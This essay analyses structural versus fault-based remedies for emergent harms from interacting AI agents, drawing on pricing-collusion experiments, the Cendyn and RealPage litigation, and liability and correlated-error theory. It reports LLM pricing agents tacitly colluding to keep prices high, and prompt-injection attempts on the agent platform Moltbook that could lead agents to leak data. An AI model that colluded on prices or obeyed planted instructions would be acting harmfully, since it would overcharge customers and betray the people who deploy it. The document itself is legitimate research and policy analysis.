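# Structural Remedies for AI Harms That Have No Identifiable Wrongdoer

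## Harm without a wrongdoer, and what a structural remedy is

A structural remedy is a measure that changes the number, variety, connections or timing of the actors in a system, whether or not anyone did wrong. Examples include breaking up a dominant company and a rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Governments more often respond to harm with conduct-based enforcement, in which a court or regulator finds a party that broke a duty or a prohibition, and punishes it, orders it to stop or makes it pay. This is harder with some artificial intelligence (AI) harms, which are emergent, meaning that they come from the interaction of several systems. Each system may have behaved acceptably by itself, so there may be no party at fault. Whether governments should change the structure instead depends on how real such harms are, what causes them, and whether the available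 measures reduce them.

### Two shops and no agreement

Pricing is the clearest example. Two shops sell similar goods, and each owner sets up an AI agent to maximize the shop's long-run profit. An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly towards a goal without a person approving every step. Each evening, the agent receives both shops' prices and its own shop's sales, then sets the next day's price. The two agents exchange no messages. One day, one agent cuts its price and takes some of the other shop's customers. The next day, the other agent cuts its price too, and both shops earn less. After several such rounds, the cuts stop and prices settle above the competitive level.

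That level, called the competitive benchmark or Nash price, is the price at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price in a single round. If the two shops sell identical goods, the benchmark is roughly the cost of supplying one more unit, since at any higher price either shop could undercut the other by a penny and take all the customers. The benchmark is higher if customers have some preference between the shops. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the benchmark without any agreement between the sellers.

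Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this situation in an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Each simulated firm handed its pricing to a separate agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and did not reveal that the rival was a computer. Prices and profits quickly rose well above the benchmark. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with the newer model GPT-5.2. The researchers also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the reasoning was at least part of the cause. The market was simulated, but the paper lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the businesses that have adopted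 generative AI for pricing.

Customers pay more, but it is hard to say who did wrong. The owners are what policy writers call deployers, people or companies that put an AI system to use, and each gave an instruction that any shopkeeper might give a manager. The provider, the company that supplied the model, sold a general-purpose product that did what the owners asked. The agents made no promise to each other, and nobody can sue a program. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) would call the agents' behaviour deviant, a term that covers agents distorting prices without explicit illegality. He reserves "unlawful" for breaches of codified rules and "criminal" for what falls under criminal law.

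One could argue that the owners should have known better. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Department of Justice: "'The model did it' is not compliance." This argument has some merit. The experiment compared two sets of instructions that differed only in a few innocent-looking lines. Both produced high prices, but one brought profits close to what a single monopolist owning both firms would earn. An owner who tried both and kept the set that produced higher prices would be hard to call innocent. An owner who wrote the same lines without considering their effect on prices would be less clearly at fault, but customers could not tell from the prices which kind of owner they were dealing with.

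### What fault-based law needs

A claimant or prosecutor must ordinarily show an identifiable actor, a breach by that actor, and a causal link from the breach to the harm, though the details vary by country and field of law. Some rules also require intent or, for price-fixing, an agreement. Interaction between AI systems can make each of these impossible to establish.

It may be impossible to identify the actor behind a harm when agents from several organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, explains that each organisation keeps records of its own agents, and that nobody can combine these records afterwards to work out what happened unless the organisations have built shared records and a shared system of identities.

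Harm can occur without anyone breaking a rule, even when the records are perfect. Reid and colleagues imagine an organisation whose agents share a pool of credits for an online service, which is refilled once a day. Each agent uses what its task requires. The credits run out well before the refill, and every agent stalls, including those that used few. An auditor could read every log and find no agent that broke a rule.

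The test for causation fails in a different way. Suppose that many households let agents shop for their insurance, and one insurer lowers its price slightly. The agents all switch to it. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all leave for the next one. Removing any one household's agent would not change this pattern, so a court that asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant would answer yes for every defendant. Reporting rules can also miss this kind of harm. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious AI incidents assumed a single system behind each incident. If officials finalised guidelines with that assumption, incidents like this mass switching might never enter the statistics.

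*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm. The usual line between explicit and tacit collusion depends on whether the parties communicate, which is unclear for agents whose signals look nothing like ours. The paper also notes that liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or ought reasonably to have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. Existing doctrines such as joint and several liability, under which a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties, help to divide responsibility but cannot create it. Courts and legislatures have begun to respond by extending duties, though some extensions cover more than others.

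### Three meanings of "no wrongdoer"

The phrase covers situations that call for quite different responses, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Sometimes the wrongdoer exists but nobody can find them. Moltbook is a social platform for AI agents, and a risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other people's agents would read. Sixty of them were duplicate posts from one actor. An agent that obeys such an instruction may pass it on to agents in companies that have never dealt with the platform, and each company sees only a small oddity in its own systems. The natural response is to improve tracing with verified identities for agents, tamper-evident logs, and tags that record where each piece of data came from. These measures repair conduct-based enforcement rather than replace it.

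In other cases, many parties contribute to a harm but none does so decisively. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, testing after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If eight websites each rewrote the previous one's story once, every site would lose a few facts, as any summary does, and a reader of the last one would be badly misinformed. Even if we could trace exactly what each site did, no site's share of the damage would look large enough to justify a lawsuit.

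In other cases, like that of the two shops, nobody breached anything, so more investigators would not help. Whether a case fits this description depends on the rules in force as well as on the events. Reid and colleagues describe several retailers' agents that drift to high prices on an online marketplace by watching one another. Their example is nearly identical to the two shops, except that the marketplace's terms forbid price collusion by sellers and their agents, so there is a breach. A legislature could do the same for a whole economy by prohibiting the outcome. Legally there would then be a wrongdoer, but prices might not fall, because the agents would still be reading each other's prices and the regulator would still have to prove what they were doing.

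A harm can have a structural cause even when someone is to blame, and a harm with no culprit isn't necessarily structural. Many people take "structural" to mean "blameless". Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, said that to him the word suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". But another forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns that the category has vague boundaries and overlaps with accidents and misuse. In 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), the car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. One can blame the engineers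 and also think that the competitive pressure needed changing.

### The levers

If a government did want to change the structure, it could pull on several things.

A structural remedy could change the number of providers. Hammond and colleagues expect many deployers of AI agents to depend on few providers (high provider concentration) because only well-resourced companies can afford to train the leading models. One remedy is a minimum interoperability standard for the infrastructure that agents use, so that deployers can switch providers without rebuilding everything and new providers can win customers.

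Increasing variety is a separate remedy from increasing the number of providers, because ten providers that trained on much the same data may offer little more variety than one. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. It can lead to correlated errors, which are mistakes that different models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A regulator could, for instance, require a payment network to run its back-up system on a different provider's model. Variety in agents' goals can matter too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), one agent held its price at $1.65 and gave avoiding price wars as a reason. High prices were harder to sustain against an agent instructed to maximise only immediate profit, which planned to price just below its rival. It is not obvious, however, how a regulator could require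 sellers to pursue only immediate profit.

Interaction topology is the pattern of who can observe, message or trade with whom. Reid and colleagues list one measure that would confine agents' communication to approved and monitored channels. This would slow the spread of a malicious instruction between companies, but it would not help with the two shops, whose agents never send a message and need only see each other's prices.

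That leaves a market's timing and information rules. On timing, Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and circuit breakers that pause activity when many agents move together. On information, the most suggestive result comes from *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), in which LLM agents sold identical goods under different set-ups. Agents that read the raw market history, including rivals' prices, and posted one price every period could keep prices high. Agents that read summaries of past results, and only every 25 or 50 periods set the probabilities from which prices were drawn, moved towards the competitive benchmark. Several features changed at once between the set-ups, and at least one set-up that ended near the benchmark left rivals' prices visible, so the result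 doesn't show that regulators should hide those prices.

Even which way to move a lever can be unclear. A market's tick size is the smallest step by which a price can change. Hammond and colleagues say in their chapter on collusion that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion, but in their chapter on governance they say that reducing the tick size may weaken the incentive to collude. They cite the same study for both claims.

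The line between structure and conduct is not sharp either. Competition lawyers often reserve "structural remedy" for the sale or break-up of a business and would call an interoperability duty behavioural. The wider definition covers both, provided that the measure does not depend on a finding of fault. Any such measure also creates new duties that require conduct-based enforcement, since a seller who evades a legally required transaction delay is an ordinary wrongdoer. The two approaches differ in what triggers them. A regulator enforces against conduct when it orders one seller to stop using rivals' prices because that seller fixed prices, but it changes the structure when it sets the same limit for every seller because the market works badly. Some countries give regulators a general authority of this kind, called a no-fault market power, to impose remedies on a badly working market without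 proving that anyone broke the law. The marketplace example in Reid and colleagues falls somewhere in between, because its automatic circuit breaker suspends agents whose price rises match, which the marketplace would see as a safety measure but the seller would see as much like a punishment.

### Where the idea comes from

Harm without an identifiable wrongdoer predates AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's actions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies combine complex interactions with tight coupling, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone understands what is happening. He expected such systems to have occasional serious accidents however well the operators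 did their jobs.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought this way of thinking to AI policy in 2019. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the malicious user or the careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from the view that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically unchanged. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They also borrowed an example from the First World War. On one prominent though disputed reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war, while the railways worked exactly as their builders intended. A third category has since become common. The *International AI Safety Report*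 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. However, its chapters on systemic risks deal with labour markets and human autonomy, and harms from interacting agents do not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

Hammond and colleagues described those harms more fully in 2025. They distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when we don't want them to. Their central point about networks is that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally, so testing each system by itself will miss the problem. They wrote that most of the risks had not yet emerged.

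In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues also consider who is able to act. They sort deployments by the rules that bind all the agents in them. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change anything. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common terms. In open environments, agents meet strangers on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single deployer can fix less by itself at each step from singular to open. This matters for policy on harms such as collusion. Deployers usually profit from collusion at their customers' expense, so Reid and colleagues conclude that a shared agreement has to make the safeguards mandatory. They do not recommend policies, and they present their list of controls as things that could in principle work. Their industry consultations also found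 that organisations in mid-2026 had many agents but rarely connected them by design, so large populations of interacting agents were still mostly a prospect in the businesses consulted. Interaction between pricing agents is further along, because two of them need no connection beyond a public price.

### What the evidence would have to show

The evidence on structural remedies comes from legal cases, theory, controlled experiments, measurements of how models fail, observation of deployed systems, case reports, field evidence from regulated markets, and the record of other industries. Each source may show a harm, a structural cause, or a remedy that worked, and these are easy to confuse. The experiment by Fish and colleagues shows a harm in a simulated market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations which found that, where two stations competed locally,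 margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This suggests that the combination caused the rise, although the stations' owners chose when to adopt. The summarised histories in Bichler and colleagues come closest to a remedy, but the researchers chose that set-up for the agents, and a real seller would have good reason to prefer the one that keeps prices high.

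## Legal cases: what fault-based enforcement can and cannot reach

In most countries, a customer of the two shops who learned that both agents were keeping prices high would have no legal case. Competition law punishes sellers for agreeing on prices, but generally not for reaching the same high price separately. Recent lawsuits over pricing software show how this distinction applies when a computer recommends the price, and what kinds of facts can make a seller liable.

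### Why high prices without an agreement are lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Under both, a seller may watch its rivals and adapt to them, as long as it decides alone. Rivals who agree to charge $10 therefore break the law even if nobody ends up paying that price, but they may lawfully arrive at $10 by watching each other, even if that is what a monopolist would charge.

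Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a seller who doesn't cut its price because it expects rivals to match the cut is behaving as any sensible seller would. A court could not easily order such a seller to stop, because the court would have to either tell the seller to ignore its rivals or set the price itself. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that these sellers do make a choice, and that penalties could change it. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

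The Federal Trade Commission tried to avoid having to prove an agreement by using its separate power over "unfair methods of competition". It brought a case against makers of a lead additive for petrol, who had each adopted practices, such as early notice of price rises, that made it easy for rivals to follow. A federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order in 1984. Without an agreement, the court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose, and found none. The two shop owners asked only for profit, so they would probably have won too.

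### The Las Vegas hotels

When competitors buy pricing software from the same vendor, a plaintiff can at least cite their contracts with it. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over such contracts, complaining that Caesars, Wynn, Treasure Island and others all licensed software from the vendor Cendyn. Cendyn's main product recommended a price for each room at least once a day and could take rivals' public prices into account. Hotels could let the product upload prices automatically, and Cendyn's marketing claimed that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

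The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software and follow its recommendations. The hotels had signed up one by one over about a decade, and the trial court found too little in the complaint to infer an agreement. On appeal, the guests dropped that claim but kept another, that the separate licences had together raised room prices.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this on 15 August 2025. The judges accepted that a licence is an agreement, but they could not see how it restrained anything in the market for hotel rooms. Each hotel remained free to ignore the recommendations, buy other software and undercut its neighbours. They compared Cendyn to a research firm that sells the same customer findings to several hotels. They also refused to consider the licences together, writing that antitrust law "provides no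 mechanism" for judging independent agreements "in the aggregate" when no single one harms competition. An emergent harm exists only in the aggregate, so this is a very direct statement that Section 1 does not reach it.

The ruling is narrower than it may look, because the judges were deciding whether the complaint could go forward, not whether the software had raised prices. They said in a footnote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. In another footnote, they left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outside company. The second question could matter for AI agents, which often set prices rather than suggest them. But a shop that runs its own agent on a rented model has not obviously handed the decision to anybody.

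The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It objected that the judges had exempted a whole category of agreements from the "rule of reason", the ordinary inquiry into whether a restraint harms competition, although experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices. US enforcement agencies had also read the law more broadly, arguing that a vendor's invitation to act collectively, followed by competitors signing contracts with that vendor, can be a violation even if the competitors have no direct agreement with each other (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). The ruling therefore remains in force in the western states, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. Even the agencies'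 theory requires an invitation from a vendor, and the two shops' agents received none.

### What RealPage did differently

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage's software collected landlords' private records, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. According to the statement, rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage meetings. The government alleged that everyone involved knew the software would align their rents, and quoted them using the phrase "a rising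 tide" to explain it.

These facts allowed the government to allege agreements to share private data and agreements to align prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent software, because no rival could match its store of data without making similar deals with landlords. The company's reach was part of the complaint, although a large market share was not itself the offence. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported.

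Hardly any of this evidence would exist for the two shops. Their agents share no database, their owners attend no meetings, and no designer wrote a rule against price cuts. The shops might rent the same language model, but under *Gibson* buying from the same supplier is not an agreement. The common vendor helped the government's case mainly because it had pooled its customers' confidential information and left documents explaining why.

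The settlement resembles a structural remedy more than one would expect from a conduct case. When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not distinguish areas smaller than the country. If a building has too little history, RealPage may use records from another owner's building in a different local area, but it may not use the same records for competing owners in one area. This last rule requires a little variety in the data used for competitors. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

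A North Carolina judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has tried the facts. The company's lawyer told ProPublica that its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither statement establishes what rents would have been without the software, which economists have tried to measure separately.

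In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in the renters' class action (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A court ruled that five other attorneys general could still seek fines and injunctions, but could not recover money for residents whose claims the private settlements had resolved (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The states that had sued alongside the Justice Department also continued their case, which a court refused to dismiss in the autumn (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*).

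Enforcers also used the case to regulate the buyers of such software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge bars the company from agreeing with other landlords, expressly or tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. If the company buys from a vendor other than RealPage, the vendor must certify that the product follows the rules. Neither this document nor the RealPage settlement restricts the use of public data. An AI agent could therefore read every rival's advertised rent each morning and adjust its owner's rents to match while complying with the data limits in both.

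### Laws that create new wrongdoers

Some legislatures have responded by making more behaviour unlawful. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting a price that the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff who pleads facts that make an agreement plausible need not also rule out independent action. This would help plaintiffs who suspect a secret agreement but cannot yet prove it. The law would still not help the shops' customers, because the owners neither agreed nor coerced anyone.

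New York went further, though only for housing. Its law applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows those recommendations counts as having agreed not to compete, so nobody has to prove a separate agreement. The data need not be private here either, so a landlord's agent that gathered rivals' advertised rents might fall under the law even if the landlord had never heard of RealPage.

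New York's law may not survive in court because it is so broad. RealPage sued, arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the US constitution. A federal judge in Manhattan found the company "marginally" likely to succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The injunction stops the state's attorney general from enforcing part of the law for now. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The injunction reflects only a weak prediction that RealPage will win, but a legislature that wanted to stop independent agents from acting on public prices would have to expect the same free-speech objection.

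The cities have mostly stayed closer to the facts of RealPage. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 city and county ordinances, one of which takes effect in January 2027. San Francisco, San Diego and Minneapolis target software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. Seattle prohibits specified "coordinating services", and Spokane forbids landlords to buy them. Providence bans rent-setting algorithms and named RealPage as an example. San Francisco allows penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and each month of use in each apartment may count as a separate violation. In Philadelphia a tenant can choose between $2,000 per violation and three times the actual loss.

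By August 2026, tenants had sued landlords in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia, and the city of Providence had sued the operator of a single building. These suits draw heavily on evidence from the RealPage litigation. They also show why a narrower duty is easier to enforce, because a tenant must prove which data the software used and when, but not what the landlords intended or agreed. Landlords can use the same records to defend themselves, by showing that a vendor had switched off the prohibited function before the ordinance took effect. Field evidence is needed to determine whether the bans lower rents. Most of the bans cover only private data or shared services, so they do not reach agents that simply watch the market.

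### Tracing responsibility through chains of agents

Outside pricing cases, the usual obstacle is proof. Suppose a company's purchasing agent hands part of a task to another company's negotiating agent, which calls a third company's payment agent, and the money goes to the wrong place. Each agent followed the instructions it received. No person chose this combination of agents, and the purchasing company may not know that the payment agent was involved.

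Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, explains why existing doctrines are hard to apply to this. US product law has rules for companies that supply parts and companies that assemble them, but those rules depend on somebody having chosen the parts in advance. An employer is liable for what an employee does at work, but here it is unclear who authorised the last agent. Courts can divide a loss among several wrongdoers if they can tell what each contributed, which requires a record of what passed between the agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of three companies should pay.

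Srinivasan proposes a compulsory log at every handoff, a verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume, unless someone proves otherwise, that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. These measures would help find the attacker on Moltbook, but they would not help in cases where complete logs show nothing wrong.

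In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to ease the same problem of proof. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, once a victim had shown fault, could have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. This was a loss for victims who have difficulty proving how a fault led to their harm. But the presumption depended on someone being at fault, so the directive would not have helped victims when no one was.

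The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, drops that requirement. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When judging whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, which comes close to recognising harm from interaction. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

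However, liability still requires a defective product, and the directive covers only certain losses suffered by individuals: death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover paying too much for groceries. A company that loses money because another company's agent misled its own agent cannot claim under the directive either.

### The case for repairing fault and liability

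One can accept that these gaps are real and still doubt that governments should reorganise markets. A prohibition punishes only the sellers who break it, whereas a structural remedy burdens every seller, including those that harmed nobody, and may leave all of them worse off if the regulator misjudges the market. On this view, governments should respond to a gap with a better prohibition, or with a rule that makes someone pay without proof of fault.

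The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 to prohibit certain classes of pricing algorithm, without requiring proof of an agreement. Courts look for communication between human sellers because they cannot inspect the strategy in a manager's head, but an enforcer can inspect a program or test how it responds to invented market histories. The enforcer would look for reward and punishment, as when an algorithm responds to a rival's price cut with a steep cut of its own and returns to the high price once the rival does. Harrington suggested that researchers identify what to ban by producing collusion in simulated markets, finding what the colluding algorithms have in common, and checking that a ban would not also prohibit efficient pricing.

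This largely answers Turner, since a court can order a seller to stop running a program without setting any prices itself. It would also give the shops' customers a wrongdoer. But an honest competitor also cuts prices after a rival does, and an enforcer would have to distinguish this from punishment. That is harder with an LLM agent, which has no fixed pricing rule to read and may behave differently after a small change to its instructions. A ban on punishment could also miss some high prices, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2024 that near-monopoly prices can arise between two algorithms that each pursue their own revenue and encode no threats.

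Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024 to audit what an algorithm did instead of how it works. Their test uses a quantity called calibrated regret. The auditor takes all the rounds in which a seller charged a particular price and asks how much more the seller could have earned in those rounds with a different price, leaving rivals' prices as they were. Adding this up over every price charged, and averaging over all *T* rounds, gives:

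*R* = (1/*T*) Σₚ maxₚ′ Σ₍ₜ : ₚₜ₌ₚ₎ [*u*ₜ(*p*′) − *u*ₜ(*p*)]

Here *p* is a price that the seller charged, *p*′ is an alternative, and *u*ₜ is the seller's profit in round *t*. A seller competing as hard as it can will have little regret. Suppose two shops both charge $10 for an item that costs them $6, split 100 customers a day, and can change prices only in steps of ten cents. Each shop earns $200 a day. If one had charged $9.90 while the other stayed at $10, it would have won all the customers and earned $390. Its regret is $190 a day, so the shop fails the audit even if it never spoke to its rival or intended to collude.

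The regulator will rarely know the true cost, so the seller passes if some plausible cost would make its regret small. A shop could pass by persuading the auditor that the item cost $9.80. The auditor must also estimate how many customers would have come at $9.90, which is difficult if the shop never tried that price. A regulator with invoices and sales data might solve these practical problems. Of all the proposals for extending fault, this one fits the two shops best, because it judges each seller separately and doesn't require agreement, intent or threats. But neither pricing proposal would help victims of the Moltbook attacks or readers of a news story that eight websites have rewritten in turn.

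Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it took every reasonable care, applies more widely. The economist Steven Shavell gave the main argument for it in 1980. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes enough care owes nothing, so it has no reason to reduce an activity that remains dangerous. Under strict liability, it also pays for the harm that remains, so it has a reason to consider doing less of the activity. A deployer might therefore connect fewer agents without a regulator setting the number. Insurers could add to this effect. An insurer covering a thousand companies that all depend on one model would face a thousand claims at once if the model failed, so it might charge less to a company that used a different one.

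This works well where the culprit is hidden. If a company's agent obeyed an instruction planted on Moltbook and leaked customers' data, the company would have to compensate them even if nobody found the attacker. It works less well for the eight websites, because a court must still decide what each of them caused. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, when women whose mothers had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. But each manufacturer had sold a drug that could have caused the whole injury, whereas one website's rewrite lost only a few facts.

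For the two shops, strict liability fails for a more basic reason. The customer would not need to prove carelessness but must still have suffered a loss the law recognises, and paying a lawful price is not one. A legislature would first have to declare the overcharge an injury, and a court would then need something like Hartline and colleagues' audit to calculate it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, and that the law should treat agents as capable of having duties even though they have no rights. An agent built this way would refuse to fix prices with a rival's agent, and ought to refuse a planted instruction to steal data. It could still keep the shop's price at $10, because tacit collusion is legal. The eight websites' agents could also keep rewriting the news, because no law forbids an imperfect summary.

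A no-fault compensation fund pays people who have been harmed without requiring them to prove that anyone did wrong. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries in a similar way since 1974. A fund financed by AI providers could pay the victims of an attacker whom nobody can find, and people harmed by the combined effect of many small contributions. It could also pay the shops' customers, though working out each person's overcharge might cost more than the overcharge itself.

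Compensation leaves the structure in place. The shops' customers would receive their refunds and then go back to paying $10. In the RealPage litigation, the renters' money compensates them for past rents, while the limits on data in the federal settlement are meant to affect future ones. A government could design a fund's levy both to pay compensation and to change the structure, for instance by charging more to providers on whom many deployers depend. But because that levy would be meant to change how concentrated the market is, the government would need to know whether concentration was causing the harm.

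## Theory: how concentration, similarity and connections produce harm

Concentration can cause harm in several ways, and the right remedy depends on which one is causing the harm. Deployers that rent the same AI model may all make the same mistake at once. A few sellers may find it easier than many to keep prices high. Agents that read one another's output may spread one agent's mistake to the others. Each process has a simple mathematical model that identifies the quantity a remedy would have to change, and sometimes by how much. These mathematical models cannot show that any real market suffers the harm.

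### Errors that do not average out

Suppose ten investment funds each use an AI agent to estimate what a share is worth, and the market price settles at the average of their estimates. If one agent guesses too high and another too low, their errors mostly cancel out. But if all ten misread a sentence in the annual report in the same way, the average is as wrong as any single estimate.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply a standard formula to this problem. Let *s*² be the variance of one agent's error, which measures how large its errors typically are. Let *r* be the average correlation between two agents' errors, and *N* the number of agents. The variance of the average error is then:

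*V* = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r*·*s*²

The formula comes from squaring the average error. This gives *N* terms in which an agent's error is multiplied by itself, each contributing *s*², and *N*(*N* − 1) terms in which it is multiplied by another agent's error, each contributing *r*·*s*². Dividing the total by *N*² gives *V*. As *N* grows, the first part of the formula shrinks towards zero, but the second part stays the same.

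If each agent's error has a variance of *s*² = 1 and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *r* = 0.5, the average error of ten agents has a variance of 0.55, compared with 0.10 if their errors were independent. With a thousand agents the variance is still about 0.50, the same as for two independent agents. Reducing the correlation lowers the variance far more than adding agents does. With *r* = 0.2, the variance for the original ten would be 0.28.

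Variety is therefore the remedy, but only if it lowers *r*, the correlation between agents' errors. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 for agents from the same provider and 0.2 for agents from different providers. Ten agents from one provider give a variance of 0.82, five from each of two providers give 0.52, and ten from ten providers give 0.28. If *r* were the same between providers as within them, a rule that made deployers spread their business would not reduce the variance. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider among the seven models they compared.

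Correlation matters even more where a second system is meant to catch the first one's failures. Suppose a payment network's main fraud detector and its backup each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about one day in 200.

Under this formula, better models could also make a system worse. Suppose a new generation of models reduces *s*² from 1 to 0.8, but the models are more alike, so *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Each agent becomes more accurate, yet the error that no number of agents can remove rises from 0.50 to 0.56. A provider that tested only its own model would see the improvement in accuracy but not the rise in shared error.

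Acting alike is not harmful in itself. In a simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, replacing random traders with LLM agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value, because the agents all responded correctly to the same accurate signal. The researchers then told every agent, in a commentary, that the signal overstated the value by 25–30%. When all the traders were LLM agents, the average gap between price and true value grew to between five and seven times the baseline. A regulator who forced the agents to disagree would have reduced the error caused by the commentary, but would have made prices less accurate in the market without it.

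### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

When many banks rely on the same algorithm, a rare bug can hit all of them on the same day. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can also do harm on ordinary days, even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

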